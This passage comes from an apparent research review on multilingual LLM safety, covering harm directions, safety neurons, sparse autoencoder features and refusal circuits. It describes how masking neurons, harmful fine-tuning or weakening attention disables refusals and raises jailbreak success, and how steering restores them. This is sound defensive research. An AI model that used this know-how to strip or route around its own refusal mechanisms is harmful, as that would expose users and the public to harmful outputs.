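where $\boldsymbol{\mu}_H$ and $\boldsymbol{\mu}_N$ are the means of the harmful and harmless groups. Suppose that the difference in means is $(1,1)$ in both English and Yoruba, so the two mean directions are identical. In English, the first coordinate has a variance of 1 and the second a variance of 10, which gives weights of $(1, 0.1)$. If the variances are the other way round in Yoruba, the weights are $(0.1, 1)$. The angle between these two probes is about 79 degrees.

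Limited data widens the angle further. Each Minionese probe has thousands of weights but was trained on at most 770 prompts, so many different probes would fit equally well. Unrelated vectors in a space that large are almost always nearly perpendicular, so an angle near 90 degrees may mean only that the probe found little signal. Comparing two probes trained on separate halves of the English data would show how much of the 40 to 65 degrees is noise, but Ifebi and colleagues do not report this comparison.

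Two harm directions can be separated by a large angle and still both distinguish harmful from harmless prompts. Llorente-Saguer computed two such directions at the same layer, one from the last token of the template and one from the highest value of each coordinate across the prompt's tokens. The directions were about 73 degrees apart, yet each separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUC of 0.91 to 0.99 when applied to the kind of data used to compute the other.

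Much as in the squeezed case, rotation can weaken detection at a fixed threshold even when the direction still ranks prompts well. The harm direction rotated by 73 degrees between the base and chat versions of a small Gemma model. On the chat model, the base model's direction still had an AUC of 0.922, compared with 0.979 for the chat model's own direction. But with the threshold set to flag only 1% of harmless prompts, the base model's direction caught 17.5% of harmful prompts, compared with 75.1% for the chat model's own direction.

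Mean directions can also differ between languages. Oppong and colleagues measured the gap between harmful and safe prompts in other languages along the English direction, as a percentage of the gap for English prompts. It was below 10% for every combination of language and model except Swahili on Llama, where it was 27%. For Swahili on Qwen2.5 and Amharic on Llama it was slightly negative, which means harmful prompts scored below safe ones on average.

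This contradicts Aziz and colleagues, who tested the same two languages and model families and found harm readable in both. They read layer 15 of Qwen, while Oppong and colleagues read layer 16, so depth is unlikely to explain the disagreement. The studies used different prompts, and Oppong and colleagues derived their direction from English alone. Oppong and colleagues also warn that tokenisers break Amharic into fragments, which may distort the measurement.

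Oppong and colleagues nevertheless lean towards the view that models encode harmful concepts without connecting them to refusal. Their main evidence is that literal and culturally adapted versions of the harmful prompts differ from safe prompts in almost the same way, with cosine similarities above 0.95. But both versions share a language and a set of topics, so the similarity would probably be high even if the model had not recognised the harm.

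### Action failures or weak signals

Aziz and colleagues titled their paper *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, but their evidence supports the more careful claim in their abstract, that "complete absence of harmfulness information cannot explain many" of the failures. Their AUCs rule out missing harmfulness information for blatant requests in many languages, but a weaker signal in low-resource languages is still a change in representation. Under the title's wording, such a signal is an action failure, while Ifebi and colleagues would label it mixed and Wang and colleagues would call it poor separation, so part of the dispute is about terminology.

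The researchers built a repair in which a classifier decides when to add the harmfulness direction, then examined the harmful requests in low-resource languages that the models still did not refuse. The reasons for these failures varied by model. On Gemma, the classifier had mistaken 94% of the requests for harmless. On Qwen, it had correctly flagged 68% of them, but the model did not refuse even with the direction added. Llama's failures were split almost evenly between these two kinds.

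Qwen in Amharic comes closest to the disconnected case. The classifier recognised 84% of harmful prompts, but 52% of all harmful prompts were recognised and Qwen still did not refuse them after the addition. Some of those replies may have been nonsense, because the judge counted garbled text as a non-refusal unless it clearly declined. Even so, more accurate detection could do little about most of Qwen's remaining failures, while it could address nearly all of Gemma's. All three models are dense, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and only Kompella and Mahajan's work on Sarvam-30B studies harm detection in a larger mixture-of-experts model.

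## Neurons and learned features tied to safety in several languages

A direction in the residual stream describes the model's state but does not identify the components that produce it. Several teams have therefore looked for safety neurons, whose removal weakens refusal more than removing random neurons does. If the same neurons contribute to refusal in English and Bengali, strengthening them could improve safety in both languages.

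Earlier studies disagreed about how many such neurons exist. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024), which focuses on English, reports that copying the activations of about 5% of neurons restored over 90% of safety performance. *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) puts the share below 1% of parameters and calls the neurons "language-specific", which would mean that languages share few of them.

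### Subtracting the neurons that ordinary tasks use

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Transfers Safety?*, argue that languages share safety neurons. They looked for these neurons in the attention layers, where the query, key and value weight matrices read from the residual stream and the output matrix writes back to it. They define a neuron as one row of a query, key or value matrix, or one column of an output matrix.

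For each of seven languages, the researchers collected 802 jailbreak prompts paired with refusals and 1,000 ordinary tasks paired with normal replies. They scored a neuron $N$ on a text $x$ by how far the model's output vector moves when the neuron is switched off:

$$\Delta(x,N)=\lVert \mathrm{LLM}(x)-\mathrm{LLM}_N(x)\rVert_2$$

They averaged this over the jailbreak texts and kept the top 3% of neurons in each layer, then did the same for the ordinary texts. The safety neurons are those on the first list but not the second. In a layer with 1,000 neurons, each list would have 30 neurons, and if the lists shared 28, two safety neurons would remain. The real lists overlap by more than 90%, so the safety neurons make up less than 0.3% of the total.

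The score measures any change in the output, whether or not it affects refusal. The two sets of texts also differ in both the request and the reply, so the method could select neurons that respond to dangerous topics or help word an apology. Masking the selected neurons, which means switching them off while the model runs, tests whether they matter for safety.

### How much depends on the shared neurons

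Zhang and colleagues define a language's shared neurons as the safety neurons it has in common with English. They class the other six languages (Chinese, Korean, Thai, Bengali, Afrikaans and Nepali) as "non-high-resource", although Chinese training text is plentiful. The table shows attack success rates in percent on AdvBench-x, a translation of AdvBench, and MultiJail, another multilingual set of harmful prompts. An attack counted as successful only if GPT-4o judged that the reply fulfilled the harmful request.

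| Benchmark and model | Seven languages, unmodified | Random neurons masked | All safety neurons masked | Six languages without English, unmodified | Random neurons masked | Shared neurons masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench-x, Qwen3-8B | 15.60 | 15.38 | 41.46 | 18.14 | 18.40 | 27.60 |
| AdvBench-x, Llama-3.1-8B | 30.22 | 31.54 | 66.98 | 34.33 | 34.36 | 40.67 |
| MultiJail, Qwen3-8B | 19.86 | 22.54 | 52.43 | 22.12 | 23.07 | 33.97 |
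| MultiJail, Llama-3.1-8B | 31.47 | 34.28 | 67.48 | 35.08 | 36.46 | 40.74 |

Masking random neurons changed the rates by less than three points, so both sets of selected neurons matter. On AdvBench-x, masking all safety neurons raised attack success by about 26 points on Qwen and 37 on Llama, while masking only the shared ones raised it by about 9 and 6. Zhang and colleagues call the two collapses "comparable", but these numbers don't support that.

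Only the first average includes English, but this difference cannot explain the gap. Even if masking had made the models comply with every English request, attack success in the other six languages would still have risen by an average of at least 13 points on Qwen and 27 on Llama.

The shared neurons are a subset of the safety neurons, so their effect per neuron could still be unusually large. On Llama, masking them produced about a sixth of the rise seen when all the safety neurons were masked, which would be disproportionate if they made up less than a sixth of those neurons. This comparison is rough, because masking many neurons together can also disable neurons that would have compensated for each other. A fairer test would be to mask a random sample of safety neurons of the same size, or only the safety neurons that English lacks.

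Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that refusals in languages other than English depend partly on safety neurons shared with English. But leaving the language-specific safety neurons unmasked prevents much of the damage caused by masking all safety neurons, so the results do not fully support the paper's conclusion that these languages "lack autonomous defense mechanisms" and depend on the English-aligned neurons.

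### A kernel common to six languages

Xie, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Kernel*, make a stronger case for sharing. They studied the MLP instead of attention and did not use English as the reference point. A neuron in their study is one coordinate of an MLP module's output. For each coordinate, they computed $\Delta$, its average activation on unsafe prompts minus its average on safe ones, and $\rho$, its typical spread within each group. The score is

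$$\mathrm{SCAR}=z\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\rho}\right)+z(\Delta)$$

where $z$ rescales the values within each module so that they can be compared across modules. The first term favours coordinates that separate the two groups consistently, and the second favours those with a large shift.

The safety kernel consists of the coordinates that rank among the 5,000 highest-scoring in each of six languages: English, Chinese, Italian, Korean, Thai and Bengali. Each language's top 5,000 make up less than 0.6% of all coordinates, so six random sets of that size would have almost nothing in common. The kernel contains over 1,000 coordinates in each model, which is 0.12% of the total in Qwen3-8B and 0.15% in Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows average attack success rates on MultiJail in the six languages.

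| Coordinates masked | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.40 | 26.51 |
| Random, as many as in the kernel | 17.57 | 24.18 |
| The kernel | 69.05 | 71.64 |
| The language's full list of 5,000 | 76.78 | 76.40 |

Masking the kernel, which has about a quarter as many coordinates as the full lists, did almost 90% as much damage as masking the full lists. Zhang and colleagues claimed this result for their shared neurons. Both studies can be right, because one masked parts of attention and the other parts of the MLP.

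The result does not prove that the kernel matters *because* languages share it. A coordinate that scores very highly in every language is more likely to make all six lists than one that barely qualifies in each, so the kernel probably contains many of the strongest coordinates. Masking the 1,000 or so highest-scoring coordinates on the English list would show whether an equally strong set chosen from one language does as much damage. Xie and colleagues compared the kernel with an English set of the same size only for fine-tuning, where the kernel did slightly better.

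The random control also has a weakness, because the score favours coordinates whose activations shift a lot, and switching those off probably disturbs the model more than switching off random ones. In the control for the full lists, masking random coordinates on Llama lowered attack success in Bengali from 65.7% to 46.0% and raised it in Korean from 30.5% to 41.0%. These changes largely cancel out in the average. Masking the selected coordinates raised the Bengali rate to 80.6%, a smaller change than the random mask caused.

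Xie and colleagues also tested whether the kernel can restore refusals. They recorded its average activations while a model wrote safe refusals in English and Chinese, multiplied them by four, and added them to the kernel at every token while the model handled prompts in other languages. Average attack success fell from 20.21% to 11.96% on Qwen, from 35.98% to 30.69% on Llama, and from 5.18% to 3.17% on Gemma-2-9B. Masking the kernel disabled most of Llama's refusals, but adding the refusal activations restored only a few of the refusals it had failed to give. Something outside the kernel may cause many of Llama's failures, or the English and Chinese activations may fit other languages poorly. The paper doesn't report how adding the activations affected responses to harmless prompts, so the models may also have refused more of those.

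The choice of languages had a modest effect on the kernel. Leaving out one of the six languages enlarged it by 8.3% on average, ranging from 4.0% for Italian to 17.6% for Bengali. Because the kernel is an intersection, removing a language's list can never shrink it, so only the size of the change is informative. Adding a language such as Yoruba or Amharic might shrink the kernel further.

Two studies of models that accept both images and text found a similar pattern. In one of them, *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models*, Shi, Shen and colleagues (2026) masked safety neurons in Qwen3-VL-8B across ten languages. The attack success rate rose from 30.71% to 51.23% when the danger was mainly in the image, and from 19.57% to 58.44% when it was mainly in the text. Scores on mathematics and general image tasks hardly changed, which is good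 evidence that the masking did not simply break the model.

In *One Anchor for All* (Shi, Shen and colleagues, 2026), the same group masked neurons that respond to both kinds of danger and that English shares with at least one other language. This raised the two rates by 19.73 and 31.41 points, while masking the other neurons that respond to both raised them by only 4.05 and 6.87. *Who Transfers Safety?* lacks this comparison, although the difference again depends partly on how many neurons are in each set.

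These four studies have researchers in common, so they are not independent confirmations of one another. None of them tested mixed-language prompts.

### Safety located in a fifth of the weights

Further training on harmful examples can make a chat model stop refusing harmful requests. In *Towards Understanding the Fragility of Multilingual LLMs against Fine-Tuning Attacks*, Poppi, Yong and colleagues (2024) found that doing this in one language weakened refusals in all the languages they tested. They wanted to know which weights were responsible.

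They scored each weight by multiplying how much it had changed during the harmful training by the gradient of the model's error on harmful examples in a given language:

$$\text{score}=\left|(\theta_{\text{after}}-\theta_{\text{before}})\cdot\nabla_{\theta_{\text{before}}}\mathcal{L}\right|$$

A weight scores highly if it changed a lot and the model's behaviour on those examples is sensitive to it. Copying only the top-scoring 20% of weights from the damaged model into the original model made the original about as unsafe as the damaged one.

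After Qwen-2-7B was trained on harmful English examples, the weights important for English overlapped with those for Italian by 90.5%, Chinese by 71.4%, Bengali by 67.7% and Arabic by 61.5%. Two random sets of this size would overlap by 20%. A better baseline is the 36.2% overlap with weights important for harmless English instructions, because every importance score includes the change in the weights, which raises the overlap between any two sets. By this standard, the languages share a substantial part of what the harmful training altered. On Llama-3.1-8B, the overlap with each of the other languages was 98.9% after training in English, but only 67 to 71% after training in French or Hindi.

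Overlap did not reliably predict behaviour. After harmful training in Chinese, Qwen's Chinese and English sets overlapped by 69.7%, yet the model gave harmful replies more often in English than in Chinese.

Poppi and colleagues froze the weights that were important in every language and repeated the harmful training. The model still lost its refusals, through a second set of weights that did not overlap with the first. Copying the first set into the original Qwen model raised its rate of harmful English replies from 0% to 31.7%, and copying the second raised it to 30.5%. Training can therefore disable refusal through different sets of weights, so finding one set whose change breaks refusal, even in every language, does not show that refusal is stored only there.

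The same caution applies to safety neurons, although the sets differ greatly in size. A fifth of the weights in a 7-billion-parameter model is 1.4 billion weights. The methods also differ, because masking tests what a model currently depends on, while harmful training shows which changes are enough to alter its behaviour.

### Features that change meaning between languages

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes its role hard to interpret. Sparse autoencoders are meant to separate these roles. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained on a model's activations. It converts each activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ into a much longer list of numbers $\mathbf{h}$, almost all of them zero, and then rebuilds the original vector from that list:

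$$\mathbf{h}=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}}=W_{\text{dec}}\mathbf{h}+\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry in $\mathbf{h}$ is called a feature, and a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ gives its direction in the residual stream. Training uses no labels for safety or language, so researchers have to find out afterwards what each feature responds to.

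One exploratory analysis of the small model Gemma-2-2B identified features that predict refusal in English and tested them in Spanish, Dutch and Japanese. Most lost their predictive power outside English, and the coefficients of some changed sign. For one feature, the coefficient linking activity to refusal was +0.98 in English and −0.79 in Japanese, so higher activity went with refusal in English but with compliance in Japanese.

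This could mean that English refusal features take on other roles in other languages, but chance could also produce much of this pattern. The analysis tested about 16,000 features on 200 prompts. Even if only 4,000 features were active and none were related to refusal, about 200 would pass the usual 5% significance threshold by chance. Those features would fail to predict refusal on new English prompts as well as Japanese ones. Repeating the test on a second set of English prompts would show how much of the change is due to language.

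Another problem is that an automatic judge labeled each reply from only its first 30 tokens, which may not be enough to reach the refusal in a Japanese answer that avoids direct rejection. The analysis also did not switch any features off, so it cannot show what they do. The results are a reason to check features separately in each language, but they are much weaker evidence than the masking tests. They do not directly contradict those tests, since a set of neurons can support refusal in two languages even if individual features correlate with refusal differently in each.

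In *When Safety Speaks a Language*, Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026) used sparse autoencoders for every layer of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B and tested prompts in eight languages. For each language and layer, they picked the five features that best predicted a harmful reply and the five that best predicted a harmless one. They measured the overlap between two languages by dividing the number of features they share by the number of distinct features across both. Two languages that share two of their five features score 2/8, or 0.25.

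Sharing varied greatly by model and layer. On Llama and Gemma, it peaked in the middle layers, while the features that best predicted the reply were mostly in the late layers. Aziz and colleagues likewise found that a harmfulness direction pooled across languages took effect around the middle layers. On Qwen, sharing peaked in the late layers, where Arabic and Russian scored 0.515 for harmful-reply features.

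English shared the least with other languages in the late layers of all three models. On Llama, its score with every other language was at most 0.033. One shared feature gives a score of 0.11, so English and any other language typically had none in common. This fits poorly with the view that English neurons are the hub for other languages. But all the non-English prompts were machine translations, which may have given them features that the English originals lacked. The autoencoders for Llama and Qwen may also have learned finer distinctions in English, since their training text was probably mostly English. Five features per language is also a small sample, as Upadhyaya and Sikdar acknowledge.

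Switching off the five features that predicted harmful replies in Hindi, at one layer of each model, reduced harmful replies from 27.16% to 8.21% on Llama, from 50.93% to 19.64% on Qwen, and from 10.86% to 7.54% on Gemma. However, Llama and Qwen also wrote less of their answers in Hindi, and more than a fifth of their replies were no longer fully fluent. The judge was instructed to count incoherent replies as safe, so some of the improvement may come from incoherent text.

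Upadhyaya and Sikdar found that these side effects were larger when the safety features pointed in similar directions to the features that identify the language. In the clearest case, they replaced Qwen's Vietnamese harmful-reply features with Chinese ones and switched off its Vietnamese harmless-reply features. The share of lines written in Vietnamese fell by 61 percentage points. When they repeated the test with features nearly perpendicular to the language features, the output stayed in Vietnamese, but harmful replies fell by 2.4 points instead of 4.0. A component can therefore affect safety in several languages and also carry information about which language the model is using.

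### Do neuron counts explain safety?

Zhang and colleagues describe the scarcity of safety neurons as a primary reason that models fail outside English. In their plots, attacks succeed less often in languages that have more safety neurons and in languages that share more of them with English. They report no correlation coefficient because the relationship is not linear, although a rank correlation would not require linearity.

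Another of their results seems to imply the opposite. If each list contains the top 3% of neurons, the number of safety neurons depends only on how much the jailbreak and ordinary lists overlap. On Llama, the lists overlap by 94.8% in English and 91.0% in Bengali, which leaves 5.2% of the English list and 9.0% of the Bengali one. Bengali should therefore have more safety neurons than English, even though Llama fails far more often in Bengali. The overlaps on Qwen and Gemma imply the same order. The researchers may have counted neurons differently, since the English set they later trained is also larger than this calculation allows.

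Shi and colleagues likewise keep a fixed share of neurons for harmful inputs, subtract those on an equally long list for harmless ones, and count the neurons that remain. The count for a language is high when the model uses noticeably different neurons for the two kinds of input. It is therefore another measure of how well the model separates harmful from harmless prompts, much like the silhouette scores of Wang and colleagues. A correlation between this count and attack success would be further evidence that separation and safety go together, but it would not show that a shortage of these neurons causes the failures.

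Only the vision-language study by Shi and colleagues reports correlation coefficients. Across ten languages, neuron count correlated with attack success at −0.81 for dangerous images and −0.70 for dangerous text. In a linear model, neuron count would account for about 66% and 49% of the variance in attack success between languages, though both figures are imprecise with so few languages.

The amount of training text in each language doesn't fully explain this pattern, though it could contribute even if the neurons have no effect on safety. More text could improve a model's comprehension, give it more distinct responses to harmful prompts and make it refuse more often. But with dangerous images, attacks succeeded more often in Russian (45%) and Japanese (38%) than in Norwegian (28%), which has far less text on the web. Since the neuron counts follow attack success fairly closely in this test,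 they probably reflect more than the amount of text.

How many safety neurons two languages share also depends on how closely related the languages are. In the same study, the safety neurons for French, Spanish and German overlapped by about 55 to 60%, while those for Chinese overlapped with the European ones by about 30 to 40%. Chinese has plenty of training text, so a shortage of data cannot explain its lower overlap. A language could therefore share few safety neurons with English and still have effective ones of its own.

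To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare languages with similar amounts of text and similar comprehension but different neuron counts. Training models to use more shared neurons makes them safer, but it also teaches them to refuse in the languages concerned, so it cannot show that the higher count caused the improvement.

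## Tracing the refusal circuit of one multilingual model

Masking can show that a set of neurons matters for refusal, but not how a model gets from a harmful request to a refusal. To find that out, researchers trace a circuit, a set of connected components that together produce a behaviour. Kompella and Mahajan traced one in Sarvam-30B in August 2026, using paired malicious and benign prompts in six languages. They conclude that the model detects harm in Indian languages even when it fails to refuse, and that the failure occurs in the later steps that should turn detection into refusal.

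Sarvam, an Indian company, built the model for 22 Indian languages. It has only 19 layers. Its expert blocks, which take the place of MLPs, each contain 128 experts plus a shared one that processes every token. A small scoring function called a router picks six of the 128 for each token. The model writes out its reasoning before it answers, so many tokens can separate the prompt from the refusal.

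### Crediting a component with part of a refusal

Kompella and Mahajan used two methods to score components. Both start from the logits, the raw scores that a model gives to every possible next token before converting them into probabilities. Each component adds its output to the residual stream, so the final vector is a sum. Apart from a rescaling step, which researchers hold fixed, each logit is therefore a sum too. Direct logit attribution computes each component's share of it:

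$$\mathrm{DLA}_c=(\mathbf{w}_R-\mathbf{w}_C)^{\top}\mathbf{o}_c$$

Here $\mathbf{o}_c$ is the output of component $c$, and $\mathbf{w}_R$ and $\mathbf{w}_C$ are the unembedding vectors for a token that opens a refusal and one that opens a compliant answer. Suppose the late experts score +3, late attention scores −2 and everything else adds up to +0.5. The total of +1.5 makes the refusal token about 4.5 times as likely as the compliant one.

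This method counts only a component's direct contribution to the output, so an early layer that detects harm and passes the information on gets almost no credit. The scores can also mislead when a later component erases what an earlier one wrote. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found this in a four-layer model, where six of the eight heads in one layer removed about 90% of an earlier head's output. Direct logit attribution still credited the earlier head with favouring particular words, even when the researchers replaced the head's input with unrelated text, so the credit was spurious.

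Gradient-times-activation includes the indirect effects. If $F$ is the lead of refusal over compliance, the score is

$$\mathrm{score}_c=\mathbf{o}_c^{\top}\frac{\partial F}{\partial \mathbf{o}_c}$$

The gradient runs back through all later layers, so the score covers every route from the component to the output. The score equals the rate at which $F$ changes as one scales up the component's output. A component with a score of −2 works against refusal, and halving its output should raise $F$ by about 1.

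One backward pass through the model scores all the components, whereas testing them individually takes a separate run for each. The scores are less accurate, however, because a gradient describes only small changes. The evidence for this comes from attribution patching, a closely related method that multiplies the gradient by the difference between a component's activations on two prompts. In an early test reported in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), the estimates accounted for only 27% of the variation in the real effects. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, identified two ways the method overlooks components that matter.

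*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) traced 80% of attribution patching's error on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to four components. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) cites evidence of a systematic bias from the softmax, the step in which attention divides its weight among positions. Attribution scores for attention therefore need particular care, and only an intervention can confirm them.

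### From a shared harm direction to a late refusal

At layer 11, a little past the middle of Sarvam-30B, the harmfulness directions for English and the Indian languages have a cosine similarity of 0.90. Oppong and colleagues found near-zero similarities between English and African languages in dense models. Sarvam-30B's training concentrated on the languages being compared, which may explain much of the difference.

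However, cosine similarity ignores length. If the harmful and harmless averages differ by $(10,0)$ in English and by $(2,0)$ in Hindi, the cosine is 1 even though the Hindi signal is five times weaker. The result shows the model represents harm in the same way across these languages, but the representation could be too weak in some of them to trigger a refusal.

Kompella and Mahajan also measured how the model's state differs between when it refuses and when it answers. This difference grows in the late layers and is almost perpendicular to the harmfulness direction. The angle is weak evidence by itself, because most unrelated vectors are nearly perpendicular and the researchers measured these two at different points. But it rules out the simplest mechanism, in which the model carries the harm signal forward unchanged and that signal produces the refusal, so some component has to read one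 direction and write the other.

According to Kompella and Mahajan, Sarvam-30B builds up its refusal as it generates text rather than in a single pass. Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, found a more abrupt pattern in six Qwen models that reason before answering. They measured how much the MLPs raised a model's preference for typical refusal words over compliant ones on harmful prompts, then subtracted the same figure for harmless prompts. The difference stayed low a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the reasoning, then jumped to a median of 16.8 just before the first word of the answer. A probe could detect harmfulness throughout.

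The jump may look abrupt partly because of how it was measured. In the middle of a reasoning passage, the next word is unlikely to start a refusal, even if the model later refuses. The measure might therefore miss a growing tendency to refuse until the answer begins. Weng and colleagues found the same jump with three other versions of the measure, but all of them depend on how the model scores possible next words. Steering the model at different points in the reasoning would show more directly when the decision becomes hard to change.

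### Experts that write refusal and attention that opposes it

In Sarvam-30B, a late expert block pushes the output towards refusal and late attention pushes against it. Kompella and Mahajan call these the writer and the opposer.

Weng and colleagues found a similar split between MLPs and attention in dense models, although they did not compare languages. They studied 18 pairs of models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, each a base model and the chat model its developers trained from it. In all 18 chat models, the MLPs contributed more to refusing harmful prompts than attention did, mostly in the late layers. Attention's contributions for and against refusal largely cancelled out, but those against were about 1.2 times as large, so its net effect was slightly against refusal.

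The researchers also tested how attention and the MLPs connect by running a model on harmless prompts while inserting attention outputs from matching harmful ones. In Google's Gemma4-12B, this raised the number of harmless requests refused from 14 to 58 out of 100. When they also restored the original outputs of a few later MLPs, refusals fell back to 16. So the information about harm that attention carries affects refusal largely through later MLPs. But when the same model reasoned before answering, inserting the attention outputs raised refusals only from 8 to 9. Sarvam-30B is a reasoning model, so its refusals may not depend on this link.

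A control in that experiment gives some independent evidence for an opposer. Resetting late attention instead of late MLPs increased the effect of the inserted outputs by 15% in Llama and 35% in Qwen, so late attention in those models had evidently been counteracting the change. In Gemma, resetting late attention reduced the effect by 19%.

Kompella and Mahajan found that weakening late attention in Sarvam-30B often produced a refusal on prompts that the model had previously answered harmfully. Late attention is therefore unlikely to oppose refusal only because it damps whatever earlier components have written, as the erasing heads in the four-layer model do. If that were the full explanation, weakening it should have strengthened the reply the model already favoured, which for these prompts was the harmful answer.

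An earlier study of reasoning models, *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025), also found attention that works against refusal. It traced a sudden loss of refusal at the end of the reasoning to a small number of attention heads, which it named refusal suppression heads. It did not compare languages either.

Training may explain why refusal fails to transfer to other languages even when harm detection transfers. Weng and colleagues found that chat training increased the MLPs' contribution to refusal in every pair of base and chat models, while harmfulness was already readable in the base models and did not become consistently easier to read. The share of the MLPs' positive contribution that came from the last quarter of the layers rose from 23% to 64%. If safety training mainly builds this late step, and does so from mostly English examples, the step would probably work less well in other languages.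 Comparing the same base and chat models on prompts in several languages would test this.

### Different experts for different languages

Kompella and Mahajan also compared which experts respond to harmful prompts in English and in the Indian languages. The overlap was 0.43 at layer 11 but only 0.03 at layer 18, near the output. Two random lists of ten from the 128 experts would have fewer than one in common on average, so the overlap at layer 18 is close to what chance would produce.

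The model uses many of the same experts to detect harm in each language, but different ones to write its reply. Safety training in English would mainly teach refusal to the experts that handle English, and those that handle Hindi or Tamil might never learn it. Kompella and Mahajan suggest this routing difference as a possible cause of the failures, but did not test whether it is.

The same drop occurs with harmless text. *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* (Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared which experts four models used for translations of the same ordinary sentences. Routing was most similar to English in the middle layers and less similar in the first and last ones. *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) reports the same pattern for English, Chinese and Arabic. In dense models, Upadhyaya and Sikdar likewise found that English shares few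 safety features with other languages in the late layers.

The fall in overlap from 0.43 to 0.03 probably occurs partly because late layers prepare words in a particular language, so it would also occur in languages where the model refuses reliably. To link routing to refusal failures, researchers would have to show that overlap is lower in languages where refusal fails more often, after controlling for how well the model knows each language. This control is needed because Bandarkar and colleagues found that models perform better in languages whose middle-layer routing is similar to that of English.

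*RARE* (Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence against another version of the routing explanation, in which harmful prompts in Indian languages never reach the experts responsible for refusal, though it did not test multilingual prompts. In three mixture-of-experts models, it compared a refusal and a compliant answer to the same harmful request. The two answers used more similar sets of experts than refusals of two different requests did. Routing thus depends mostly on what the text is about, and a model can refuse or comply along nearly the same route. These results don't rule out the first version, in which each language has its own route and only some of the experts along it have learned to refuse.

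An expert may also be associated with harmful prompts without contributing to refusal. *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) looks for experts involved in refusal by comparing how often the router ranks each one first on 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts. Routing depends mostly on topic, so a difference in frequency may reflect only what the prompts are about. Masking experts, as *SAFEx* (2025) did with those it identified as critical to safety, reveals more about what they do.

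The direct test would be to route harmful Hindi prompts through the late-layer experts that English uses and see whether refusals return. Bandarkar and colleagues did something similar when they made the routers favour experts that are active on mathematics and medicine tasks in English. Accuracy on those tasks in other languages typically rose by 1 to 2%, but the change helped only in the middle layers and made performance worse elsewhere. Forcing the late layers to use English experts could therefore damage the model's Hindi, which would make any increase in refusals hard to interpret.

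### What restores refusal, and at what cost

Kompella and Mahajan then tried to restore refusal on prompts that Sarvam-30B had failed to refuse. Adding the harmfulness direction at every step of generation restored refusal on 65% of these prompts, compared with about 13% for a random vector, while the model refused 4% of benign prompts. This is the best evidence in the study that the model uses the harm signal.

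It fits less well with the claim that detection is intact. The recovery suggests a signal that is present but too weak, although a strong enough intervention could also overcome a poor connection. Comparing the signal's strength on refused and answered prompts in each language would help distinguish these explanations.

Adding a vector may also work by changing which experts the router selects, which cannot happen in a dense model. In *RARE*, four steering methods developed for dense models had an average success rate of 9.5% on Mixtral, another mixture-of-experts model, but 51.8% when Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues kept the original routing. Keeping the original routing in Sarvam-30B would show whether the harmfulness direction restores refusal by changing what the experts receive or by changing which experts the router selects.

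Halving the output of the opposing attention recovered 54% of failures. Kompella and Mahajan measured the cost in perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts ordinary text. For a text of $N$ tokens to which the model assigns probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_N$, it is

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_i\right)$$

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one tenth has a perplexity of 10, and lower perplexity is better. Halving the attention multiplied perplexity by 1.09, so the typical probability of the correct token fell by about 8%.

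Kompella and Mahajan think this repair does little harm to the model's fluency, but they measured perplexity only on English text. A change to the late layers probably harms English least, since those layers differ most between languages and English had the most training text in most of the models studied so far. The same change could make the model's Hindi or Tamil much less fluent, or cause it to reply in English. When Upadhyaya and Sikdar replaced safety features in dense models that overlapped with the features identifying the language, the models switched language.

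Amplifying the expert block that produces refusal damaged fluency too much to be useful. The block probably contributes to the choice of every word, so amplifying it also amplifies effects unrelated to refusal. An important source of refusals can therefore be a bad place to intervene.

Editing individual attention heads had no useful effect, but many replies in that test ended before reaching a verdict, and the gradient scores may have picked the wrong heads. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026), a study of English prompts, also found that editing heads had little effect. It replaced one head's output at a time with that head's output from a prompt the model had answered. Even the most effective heads reversed only 3 of 49 unnecessary refusals, and replacing the outputs of 15 heads reversed none of 10 refusals of harmful requests. If many heads each contribute a little, weakening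 a whole layer's attention can work even when editing one head doesn't.

The two successful interventions cannot be ranked on these results. Kompella and Mahajan tested each on a different, small set of prompts. Even with 100 failures in each set, chance alone could easily produce the gap between 65% and 54%. One set may also have contained more requests that the model was close to refusing anyway. Choosing between the two as repairs would require measuring refusals of harmful and benign prompts, and fluency in every language, on the same test set.

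### What recurs in other models

Kompella and Mahajan repeated the analysis on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model from Alibaba unrelated to Sarvam-30B. The gradient method again found late experts pushing towards refusal and attention pushing against it. However, the strength of the intervention did not carry over, and they conclude that it depends on the architecture. With only two models, they cannot tell which feature of the architecture is responsible, or whether differences in training matter more.

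The dense models show similar variation, even within one family. Weng and colleagues found that resetting the later MLPs removed 65% of the effect of inserting harmful attention outputs in Qwen3-8B, but only 19% in the newer Qwen3.5-9B. A map of the components involved in refusal may therefore be useful for many models, but the size of any adjustment has to be worked out for each one.

The closest comparison across languages is a study of dense models by Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bridges Safety?*. They looked for connections between safety neurons in neighbouring MLP layers, in English and nine other languages. They recorded a connection, which they call a pathway, if either of two conditions held:

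- The two neurons were active together unusually often on unsafe texts.
- Setting the first neuron to its average value on benign texts changed the activity of the second.

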